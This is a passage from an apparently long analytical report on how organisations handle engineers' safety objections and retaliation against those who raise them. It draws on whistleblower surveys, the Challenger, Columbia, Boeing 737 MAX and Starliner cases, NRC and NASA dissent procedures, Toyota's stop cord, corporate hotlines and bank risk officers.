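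The law can likewise protect only part of a disclosure. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board describes a case in which a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs gave patients' medical records to members of Congress and to other people outside the government, to draw attention to what he considered poor treatment. The law protected his disclosures to Congress but not those to the other people. An employer that punished him could cite the unprotected disclosures as its reason, whatever its real motive.

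The best evidence would be how the employer treats others who break the same rule. If 40 developers had sent work files to private addresses and the company had dismissed only the engineer, her claim of retaliation would be much stronger. Usually only the company has the records that would show this. The company may also have searched only her email, in which case she did break the rule, but the decision to search was the retaliation. Disputes over dismissals at OpenAI have raised similar questions.

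The order of events can be unclear too. Dyck and colleagues found a wrongful dismissal suit in 5 of the 17 cases with a named employee, but could not tell whether the company had dismissed the employee for raising the fraud internally or the employee had exposed it in revenge for losing the job. A survey based on the employee's account will tend to record such a case as retaliation, while the personnel file will record misconduct or poor performance. The board adds that managers who explain their decisions badly can appear to be retaliating when they are not.

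### Engineers

The best-known engineering case is that of Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, who worked in the early 1970s on BART, the new rail system for the San Francisco Bay Area. They doubted that the automatic control system, which was meant to run the trains and keep them apart, had been tested well enough. They raised their concerns with their managers, were not satisfied with the response, and went to a member of BART's board of directors, who made the concerns public. The board backed management, and BART dismissed all three in March 1972.

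That October, a train failed to slow down at Fremont station, ran off the end of the track and injured several people. A faulty electronic component caused the accident. The engineers had not predicted that specific fault, but the accident supported their general doubts about the system. They sued BART and settled for a total of $75,000. BART's managers had accused them of insubordination and lying, and the engineers had denied their part in the disclosure when managers asked about it. BART's stated reason for firing them was therefore partly true, but the settlement did not establish whether it was the real reason.

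Two of the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' list were engineers. George Galatis of Northeast Utilities, who raised concerns about the handling of spent nuclear fuel, appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine. Coworkers turned against him, and he left, probably with a payment from the company to go. He said he would not blow the whistle again. The other engineer, David Armitage of the lottery company GTECH, had no recorded job loss or change in responsibilities.

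Even the largest surveys include few people comparable to engineers who raise safety objections. In the 2010 federal survey, only 4.6% of those who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious example was a danger to public health or safety. If they reported it and were identified as often as everyone else, a retaliation rate for safety reports would be based on about 60 of the 42,000 people in the survey. Surveys of companies have the same problem. If 3% of the 2,845 Americans in the Initiative's survey were engineers, and they were as likely as the others to have reported misconduct, only about 25 engineers had reported misconduct of any kind.

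Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies. Half of the employees who witnessed misconduct did not report it. The dataset could include thousands of engineers who did. To be useful for this report, it would have to separate people who reported misconduct by job and by what they reported, and include those who had since left their companies.

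## Accident investigations in engineering

Accident investigations cover far fewer people than surveys do, but investigators can read the charts and messages, question both sides and sometimes work out who objected to whom and when. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they could do this for almost all of the evening before the launch.

### Challenger: the night before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

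The afternoon before Challenger's launch, the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling heard that the night would be very cold and called his engineers together. He then phoned Allan McDonald, who represented the company at the launch site in Florida. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F (12°C). McDonald arranged a conference call with NASA and asked that the engineers, not the programme managers, make the company's decision. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the call from testimony.

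Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber would be harder and slower to close the gap. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was the 53°F flight, after which he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that gas had got past the first one. When someone pointed out that a 75°F flight had also come back with soot in the joint, Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had much more. NASA asked him to put numbers on his concern, and he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had.

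Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching Challenger below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, rejected the reasoning. Mulloy's colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but also that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to the authority to stop the launch that evening, and NASA would probably have postponed it if Thiokol had repeated its recommendation.

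Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs again. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah, but he thought he had done all he could and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing from an engineer.

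Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would not work, and he couldn't. Suppose everyone on the call had put the chance of a fatal leak at 10%. That would have been far too high to show that the launch was safe but far too low to show that it was unsafe, so the decision would have depended on which of the two Thiokol had to show. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have correctly proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

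Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

The objection also shrank as it went up the hierarchy.

| Who | What they knew of the objection before the launch |
|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz, Marshall's managers for the boosters and the shuttle | They heard the whole argument on the call. |
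| William Lucas, Marshall's director | He knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and understood that the matter was settled. |
| Arnold Aldrich, manager of the shuttle programme | He knew nothing of it, although Mulloy and Reinartz phoned him that night about the ships that would recover the boosters. |
| Jesse Moore, head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, launch director | They knew nothing of it. |

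Mulloy said that the problem belonged at his level and had been resolved there, and that no launch rule had been broken. Once Thiokol had changed its recommendation, no formal objection remained to pass on.

### What became of Boisjoly and McDonald

McDonald had kept arguing in Florida while his colleagues conferred in Utah. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let NASA fly the boosters outside their tested range. By his own account he also refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his superior signed it. According to the Online Ethics Center, the commission learned of the call from McDonald.

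After the two men testified, Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility and cut Boisjoly off from NASA. Members of Congress threatened the company's contracts over its treatment of them. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and he stayed with the company until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly went on sick leave in the summer of 1986, diagnosed with post-traumatic stress, and never returned to his job. Some colleagues and neighbours blamed him for endangering the company they all depended on. His lawsuits against Thiokol failed. He won a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988 and spent years lecturing on engineering ethics.

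Thiokol did not punish McDonald or Boisjoly for objecting the night before the Challenger launch. Their trouble with the company began when they told outsiders about it, which fits the survey evidence that people who go beyond their own managers suffer more retaliation. Both men made much the same objection and turned out to be right, so this does not explain why McDonald's career recovered and Boisjoly's did not. McDonald was more senior, and the company needed someone NASA would trust to run the booster redesign. Boisjoly's health may have affected his career as much as anything Thiokol did later.

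### Accepted risk and the rules of evidence

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers involved in the launch had mostly followed the rules, although she had started her research expecting to find that they had broken them under pressure. Many engineering students learn instead that the engineers knew the seals would fail and the managers silenced them.

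The original design standard did not allow hot gas to reach the O-rings, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers measured the damage, tested how much material an O-ring could lose and still seal, found a comfortable margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then treated similar damage on later flights as within past experience. When worse damage appeared, they did more tests and widened the limits. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from their own standard through a series of steps that each look reasonable after the one before.

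The Rogers Commission described the same history more harshly, saying that managers failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of the seals, and Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Waivers were an official procedure with their own paperwork, so this was less reckless than it sounds. Boisjoly had taken part in the process too. He had warned Lund in writing in the summer of 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe, but one of the charts he showed on the call set out the reasons for continuing to fly, unchanged from an earlier presentation.

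Vaughan also argued that the objection failed by the engineers' own standards. At Marshall and Thiokol, a claim about flight safety had to be supported by numbers, and engineers who relied on a feeling could expect harsh criticism from their colleagues. Boisjoly had photographs, a physical argument and two flights that seemed to support different conclusions. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time, in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, that NASA officials had told the commission the data "didn't hold together". Even McDonald testified that the data were "not totally conclusive".

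Better data existed, at least in principle. The commission later looked at all the earlier flights, including those without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had some O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. The evidence is a little weaker than this, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the results. Boisjoly later co-wrote a reply to critics of the Thiokol charts, saying that the engineers did not have all those temperatures that night.

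Vaughan's account explains why people who were neither stupid nor wicked approved the launch, and it fits Boisjoly's own testimony better than the story that engineers were silenced. But that evening only those objecting to the launch had to prove their case. Mulloy relied on tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F, though these used a test device rather than a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included the putty protecting the seals was at 40°F. Nobody had data showing that the joint would work at 26°F, and nobody at NASA asked for any. Lund's testimony also fits Vaughan's account poorly, because he said he had not had to prove the danger before.

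The two accounts suggest different remedies. Protection from retaliation would have done little for Boisjoly that evening, because he was already objecting. He needed a rule that flying outside the tested range was reason enough to wait. Likewise, the pump engineer should not have to prove that the pump is faulty. Two unexplained alarm failures should be enough to delay the release until someone explains them.

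### Columbia: pictures of the wing

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam more than half a metre long broke off its fuel tank. According to a case study by NASA (2013), the foam hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

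The day after launch, engineers saw on film that Columbia's wing had been struck, but the film did not show how badly it was damaged. NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, the first to a manager who knew how to ask the military for them. The investigation board described these requests in an account published by Spaceflight Now, and counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One came four days into the flight, when the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha asked by email whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, nobody replied.

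Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, then asked for outside help with pictures. The team sent its request through engineering managers instead of the official channel for the flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who wanted the pictures but could not. She then told the Defense Department liaison, "I don't think we need to pursue this," according to Aerospace America. Rocha wrote a furious email reminding his superiors of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it to the managers it was about. He later said he had felt too junior to confront Ham.

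Without pictures, the team estimated the damage with software whose test data came from far smaller pieces of debris. The engineers presented their doubts along with their results, but the managers remembered mainly the conclusion that the crew was safe. As at Thiokol, the engineers had to show that something was wrong. They needed pictures to do so, and managers wanted a firm reason before requesting any. Yet the engineers were asking only for pictures of a wing, a much smaller request than the one at Thiokol to call off a launch.

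Before the board published its report, Ham said that everyone had tried to do the right thing with the best information they had. That is believable, but the information was poor partly because she had ended the search for more. In spring 2003, Furniss reported that the board chairman had told Congress that NASA failed to take up a government mapping agency's offer of images. Nobody knew then whether images would have changed anything. A later study for the board found that another shuttle might have rescued the crew, at considerable risk, if managers had recognised the damage in the first days. Rocha kept his job at NASA, and Ham lost her post in the shuttle programme.

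NASA had staff whose job was to raise such concerns. In 1986, the Rogers Commission had complained of a "silent safety" system short of money, people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find the safety staff much stronger than they had been then, but did not. They attended the mission meetings but did not press for the pictures, and they got much of their funding from the programme they were supposed to check. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its proposed changes, but NASA later wrote a formal procedure for dissent.

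Foam had come off the tank on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it seems to, because the board's investigators already had the theory in mind when they looked at the evidence. Vaughan advised the board and helped with its report.

### Boeing: employees who act for the regulator

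The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's work on the agency's behalf. They check designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft, and Boeing pays them. They have unusual authority for a safety function because they legally represent the government in those decisions.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing employee had asked in a December 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design. The investigators did not name the employee, so it is not publicly known what became of them. A question in an email is a mild form of objection, and it looks much more like a warning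 now than it could have in 2015.

A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In November 2016, while the MAX was still going through certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

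Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, objected more directly to production conditions. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were doing jobs out of order and making more mistakes, and he asked Boeing to stop the line. By his account, he said in a later meeting that the military would have stopped in such conditions, and was told that the military was not a profit-making organisation. He retired that August, before the first crash. The official inquiries blamed the design of MCAS and other factors, but not the conditions he described, so the crashes do not show that he was right.

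From March 2023 to February 2024, an expert panel reviewed Boeing's safety culture on the orders of Congress. For the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews. By then Boeing had moved the staff who do work delegated by the FAA, more than 1,000 people, away from the design engineers, opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up and appointed an ombudsperson.

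The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still affect a delegated employee's salary and furlough ranking. Some employees reported that their bosses had begun treating them differently or had changed their assignments when they had not asked for a change. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but rarely spoke to them and kept reporting to their old ones.

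Other staff had similar worries about reporting. A manager who decided on promotions and discipline could end up investigating a safety report from within his own chain of command. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not confirm that Boeing recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. People who filed reports often never learned the outcome. FAA staff also described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the Boeing employee delegated to represent the FAA.

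The panel did not say how many employees had suffered retaliation, and its interviews cannot be used to estimate a rate. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel calculated that product safety determined only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. The bonus was therefore a weak reward for listening to an objection, though this does not prove that executives neglected safety, since a crash would harm them far more than losing a bonus.

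The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). SPEEA (2024), the union for Boeing's engineers, said it regularly fought retaliation cases and accused Boeing of withholding information about one that involved delegated staff. The union said two engineers had insisted on reworking a safety analysis, the FAA had backed them, and both then received poor reviews. Boeing said its own investigation had found no retaliation.

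In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million against the company. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the colleague had decided that the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, when the panel was already interviewing people about this kind of pressure.

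### Starliner: an objection that succeeded

Boeing also built Starliner, the capsule that took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew docked after recovering four of the thrusters. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the two should come home in the same capsule.

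NASA's February 2026 report on the Starliner failure drew on an independent team's interviews with 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, about how the organisation had worked. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints a long passage on the argument over the spacecraft's return. Leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme and of Boeing's team kept signalling that they were ready to undock, while others thought that nobody yet understood the thruster failures. Engineers outside the programme felt ignored. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction", which suggests a sense of futility more than fear.

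The Space Review's *We failed them* adds that some of those interviewed felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 40 years earlier. People also remembered yelling in meetings, and Roulette, in Reuters, quotes an official who said there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams.

The leaders had reasons to want a successful flight. NASA hoped to have two companies able to carry astronauts, and now accepts that this goal influenced engineering and operational decisions. In the five years before the launch, the programme also spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so there was rarely a good time to ask for a long delay.

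The doubters still got their way, but senior officials outside the programme had to step in to get more data analysed. According to Roberto, discussions improved after Boeing replaced some key people and NASA's senior leaders recognised that they should have been more involved. NASA sent the capsule back empty in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams came home on another spacecraft the following March.

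Starliner landed safely without a crew, but a different thruster failed on the way down, and losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. Even without that failure, a safe landing would have been weak evidence that the doubters were wrong.

NASA has classed Starliner's crewed flight test as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, did not mean to compare the flight with those accidents. The classification reflected the cost, about $200 million, and what could have happened if the capsule had failed to dock. The published interviews are anonymous, so they don't show whether the people who argued against the return later suffered for it.

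### The other reasons not to launch

McDonald gave NASA three reasons to postpone Challenger's launch: the cold seals, the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas where ships would have to recover the boosters. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was also worried about the ice. If ice had destroyed Challenger, investigators would have reconstructed Rockwell's warning in detail, and Boisjoly's warning about the seals might have received little attention. Inquiries examine flights that ended badly, and they concentrate on warnings about the part that failed. The same managers may have handled many other warnings that week, sensibly or not.

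Witnesses also know the outcome when they testify. Lucas and Thomas both told the commission that they would have opposed the launch if they had known what they had since learned. They may be right, but almost anyone would say the same after seven deaths. Boisjoly and McDonald were also recalling a teleconference that had since taken on great importance in their lives, although their critics confirmed many of the points they made.

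Some findings depend less on hindsight. Whether NASA asked for proof of danger or proof of safety does not depend on how the flight ended. Lucas's belief that Thiokol's concern was settled can also be checked against what others knew at the time. An investigator could look for both kinds of evidence in the records of a successful launch. Hardy told the commission that the argument that evening had been much like those before many earlier flights. Nobody held an inquiry into those, so it is unclear how often Marshall had asked worried engineers to prove the danger and how often it had postponed a launch until the weather was warmer.

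## Tests of formal dissent channels, stop powers and independent safety staff

Accident inquiries often recommend a formal route for dissent, a power to stop work or more independent safety staff. It is hard to test whether these changes help, because organisations rarely introduce them in only some departments. Most of the evidence comes from staff surveys, counts of how often people use a procedure, and comparisons between companies.

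### The nuclear regulator's dissent process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two formal routes for employees who disagree with it on a technical question. While a document is still a draft, an employee can file a non-concurrence, a written refusal to agree with it. Once the agency has settled its position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. The agency expects employees to talk to their managers before using either route. Its rules for differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023) set a target for each step.

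| Step | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| A programme manager screens the filing | 10 |
| The programme manager tries to settle the matter informally | 10 |
| The agency appoints a review panel | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| A senior official decides | 30 |

The total is 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal can add another 77. The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list that the dissenter supplies, and none may have authority over the dissenter. They are supposed to disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives, which should prevent a manager's opinion of the engineer from affecting how they judge her objection. Although the panel is independent, it can only advise. The head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision.

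The process is also slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator. The NRC approved the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and NRC staff filed formal dissents. Under the 2023 targets, a review that began on the first day would have ended about four months after the 62 days were over, too late to affect this case, though it could have changed how the agency handled the next such request.

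In March 2026 the NRC shortened its target times for reviewing dissents. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15, while differing professional opinions should take 11 to 21. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. Staff who review a dissent now work on nothing else until they finish, which seems a clear improvement. Even 7.5 business days, though, would be too long for the pump engineer, who has four days before the release.

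The agency also now ranks each dissent by its safety significance and spends more effort on the more significant ones. Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said that many past disputes had not mattered much for safety. He may well be right, but dissenters and their managers often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety. The pump's two failures could come from a loose cable or from a fault that kills someone, and a screener who guesses that it is the cable will allow little time to investigate.

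King also said that staff use the two routes about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. This could mean that informal discussion settles nearly everything, or that people are afraid to file. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies, including the NRC and NASA, and found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy. But at the NRC, a dissenter who reaches an agreement with the decision-maker at the informal stage withdraws the filing, so some successes may be recorded as withdrawals.

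### What happened to the people who filed

NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a study of reprisal among the agency's own staff, with some figures blacked out. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although there had been no significant change since 2009.

Staff were more wary of the formal routes. In 2015 about a third thought that using them harmed a person's career, and about half did not know whether it did. Roughly 15% said they would not use them, and 82% of that group gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, published by the agency's inspector general in 2000, had already reported a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers.

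There is some evidence that they were right. In a 2010 audit, the inspector general checked claims by people who had filed non-concurrences and found that several had received a lower performance score in the next rating period, but could not link the lower scores to the filings. Each year, some people who have filed nothing also get lower scores, so a fair test would compare the filers with colleagues who had similar scores the year before.

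The agency also surveyed the filers. Many said they had suffered for filing, for example by being left out of work or passed over for development opportunities. The NRC blacked out the percentages because so few people had replied, but David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained an uncensored page on the differing professional opinions. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he calculates from the percentages that about nine people answered the first survey, so 11% means one person. Everyone who answered the second survey reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent.

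The study's best estimate was only five official complaints of reprisal in three years, and its author could not find out what had come of them. No office collected such complaints, and the agency's harassment policy did not cover harassment for dissent. The NRC has since adopted a procedure for handling allegations of retaliation against people who raise safety concerns.

The NRC handled the same problem at nuclear plants much more thoroughly. It received about 150 allegations of discrimination a year, mostly from employees and contractors of the companies it regulates, and investigated about 40. When 20% or more of a plant's workers feared retaliation, it generally thought that the plant's management might need to act. About 20% of the NRC's own employees thought that speaking up could lead to reprisal. Lochbaum concluded that the NRC had what it calls a "chilled work environment". He has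 a good case, because the agency's own definition requires only that people in several places expect reprisal. The surveys do not show how often reprisal happened. In 2026 the NRC again reprimanded a company, Holtec, over a chilled work environment (NRC, 2026).

A formal dissent at least leaves a document that outsiders can request. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress asked the NRC for every dissent its staff had filed on its current overhaul of nuclear regulations, along with management's replies. Such requests help Congress, but employees who know that Congress may read their dissents could become more reluctant to file them, and managers could become less willing to forgive employees who do.

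### NASA after Columbia

Since the Columbia accident, NASA has divided authority within each programme to make its safety staff less dependent on the programmes they check. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule, while separate "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and crew health are responsible for technical standards. These authorities have their own funding and chain of command, and a programme cannot waive a standard without their agreement.

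NASA also wrote a procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their competing arguments, and take them to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal to successive levels, up to NASA's administrator. If a Thiokol engineer had been willing to file a formal dissent before the Challenger launch, it would probably have reached the manager of the shuttle programme.

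In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from parts of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men did not fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. Objecting did not ruin either man's career. O'Connor kept his post for another five years, and Scolese became acting administrator in 2009. But they were two of the most senior people at the agency and objecting was part of their job, so their experience is little guide to how an engineer several levels down would be treated.

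NASA staff later interviewed about Starliner said there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams, although NASA's rules had included the dissent procedure for well over a decade. Either they did not know about it or they did not think it would work in those meetings. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often NASA staff use the procedure, or tracked what happens to those who do.

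### Stopping the line

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a signal to call a team leader over to help. The line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, usually within about a minute. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and a mistaken one takes only a moment of the team leader's time. The pump engineer has no such small first step, because she can only ask for two weeks or keep quiet.

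In 2007 Steve Schifferes of BBC News reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan, who had the same power, pulled theirs twice a week. He attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The two plants may have counted pulls differently, but the Ford workers are unlikely to have come across a thousand times fewer problems.

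A car plant in Fremont, California, comes closer to a test. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. It reopened two years later as a joint venture run by Toyota, with many of the same workers, who could stop the line by pulling a cord. It was soon among the best of GM's plants for quality. So American car workers will use a stop power under the right management. But Toyota also retrained them, organised them into small teams and promised to avoid layoffs, and nobody can separate the effect of the cord from the effects of these other changes. The promise may have mattered a great deal to workers wondering whether it was safe to pull the cord.

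Oil and chemical companies often give every worker, including contractors, the authority to stop a job that looks dangerous. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010, when a blowout killed 11 people. Hours earlier, a pressure test had shown that the well was not sealed, but people on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the result and carried on. Workers can use stop authority to protect themselves only if they realise they are in danger. Fear may also have played a part. In a Lloyd's Register survey a few weeks before the accident, 46% of participating crew members thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

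There is little good data on how often workers use their authority to stop work. The RAD Group, a training company, surveyed more than 2,600 employees and reported in 2011 that they stepped in about 39% of the time when they saw a colleague doing something unsafe. A common reason for not stepping in was that the colleague would become defensive or angry, which a formal right to stop the job does not prevent. The company sells training in how to intervene, and people may not remember the times they looked away, so the figure is only a rough guide.

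### Companies with busy hotlines

Most large companies have a hotline or website where employees can report misconduct. According to an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which sells such systems, many executive teams told the researchers that their goal was to have no reports at all. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American listed companies. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years. As with Edmondson's hospital units, the companies with more reported problems seem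 to have been doing better.

One objection is that well-run companies both encourage reports and stay out of court. Stubben and Welch's results make this more plausible. Companies with weaker governance and internal controls were less likely to actively use their systems, as Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes them. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, half are well run, and 40 of the well-run companies and 10 of the others have busy hotlines. If 10% of well-run companies and 30% of the others are sued, regardless of how busy their hotlines are, then 14% of the companies with busy hotlines face a lawsuit, compared with 26% of those with quiet ones.

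Stubben and Welch controlled for measurable differences between companies and looked at lawsuits that came after the reports. This order makes it unlikely that lawsuits caused the difference in reporting, but a company that was well run in the first year was probably still well run in the third, so good management could explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The result is a good reason not to aim for zero reports, but a much weaker reason to expect that promoting the hotline will reduce lawsuits.

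A hotline also needs managers who act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. The danger is that a company with a hotline but weak sanctions can appear to be dealing with misconduct while the misconduct continues. Most hotline reports are about matters such as harassment or theft, and an engineer who disagrees with her manager about two failed test runs would probably not think of calling a hotline.

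### Risk officers and the 2008 crisis

Risk managers are banks' safety staff, employed to object when traders or lenders take on too much risk. Bank losses are also easier to measure than accidents that did not happen. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American banks. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and earned a salary close to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses during 2007 and 2008. In the version published in 2013, they also had fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years, and stronger risk management was linked to lower risk over the period 1995 to 2010.

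The same objection applies here, since a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli did more than most researchers to answer it. They controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution between banks, and checked whether the result could arise from banks changing their controls in response to past risk. These methods cannot fully rule out that a bank became more cautious, perhaps under a new chief executive, and therefore both promoted its risk officer and cut its risky lending.

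The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, provided a better test. It required American banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them, and others had to create them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* compares these two groups, as well as banks just above and just below the size limits, and finds no effect on risk from either the committee or the officer.

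This weakens the case for trying to make a careless company careful by requiring it to appoint someone. It conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because the law could make a bank create the post but could not make it listen to the person in it. Ellul and Yerramilli had already suggested that some banks might appoint risk managers without giving them any real power, and their index measured rank and pay, which are closer to influence than the mere existence of a post. The most likely reading of the two studies together is that a strong risk officer helps at a bank whose leaders want one. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the officer and how much from the leaders.

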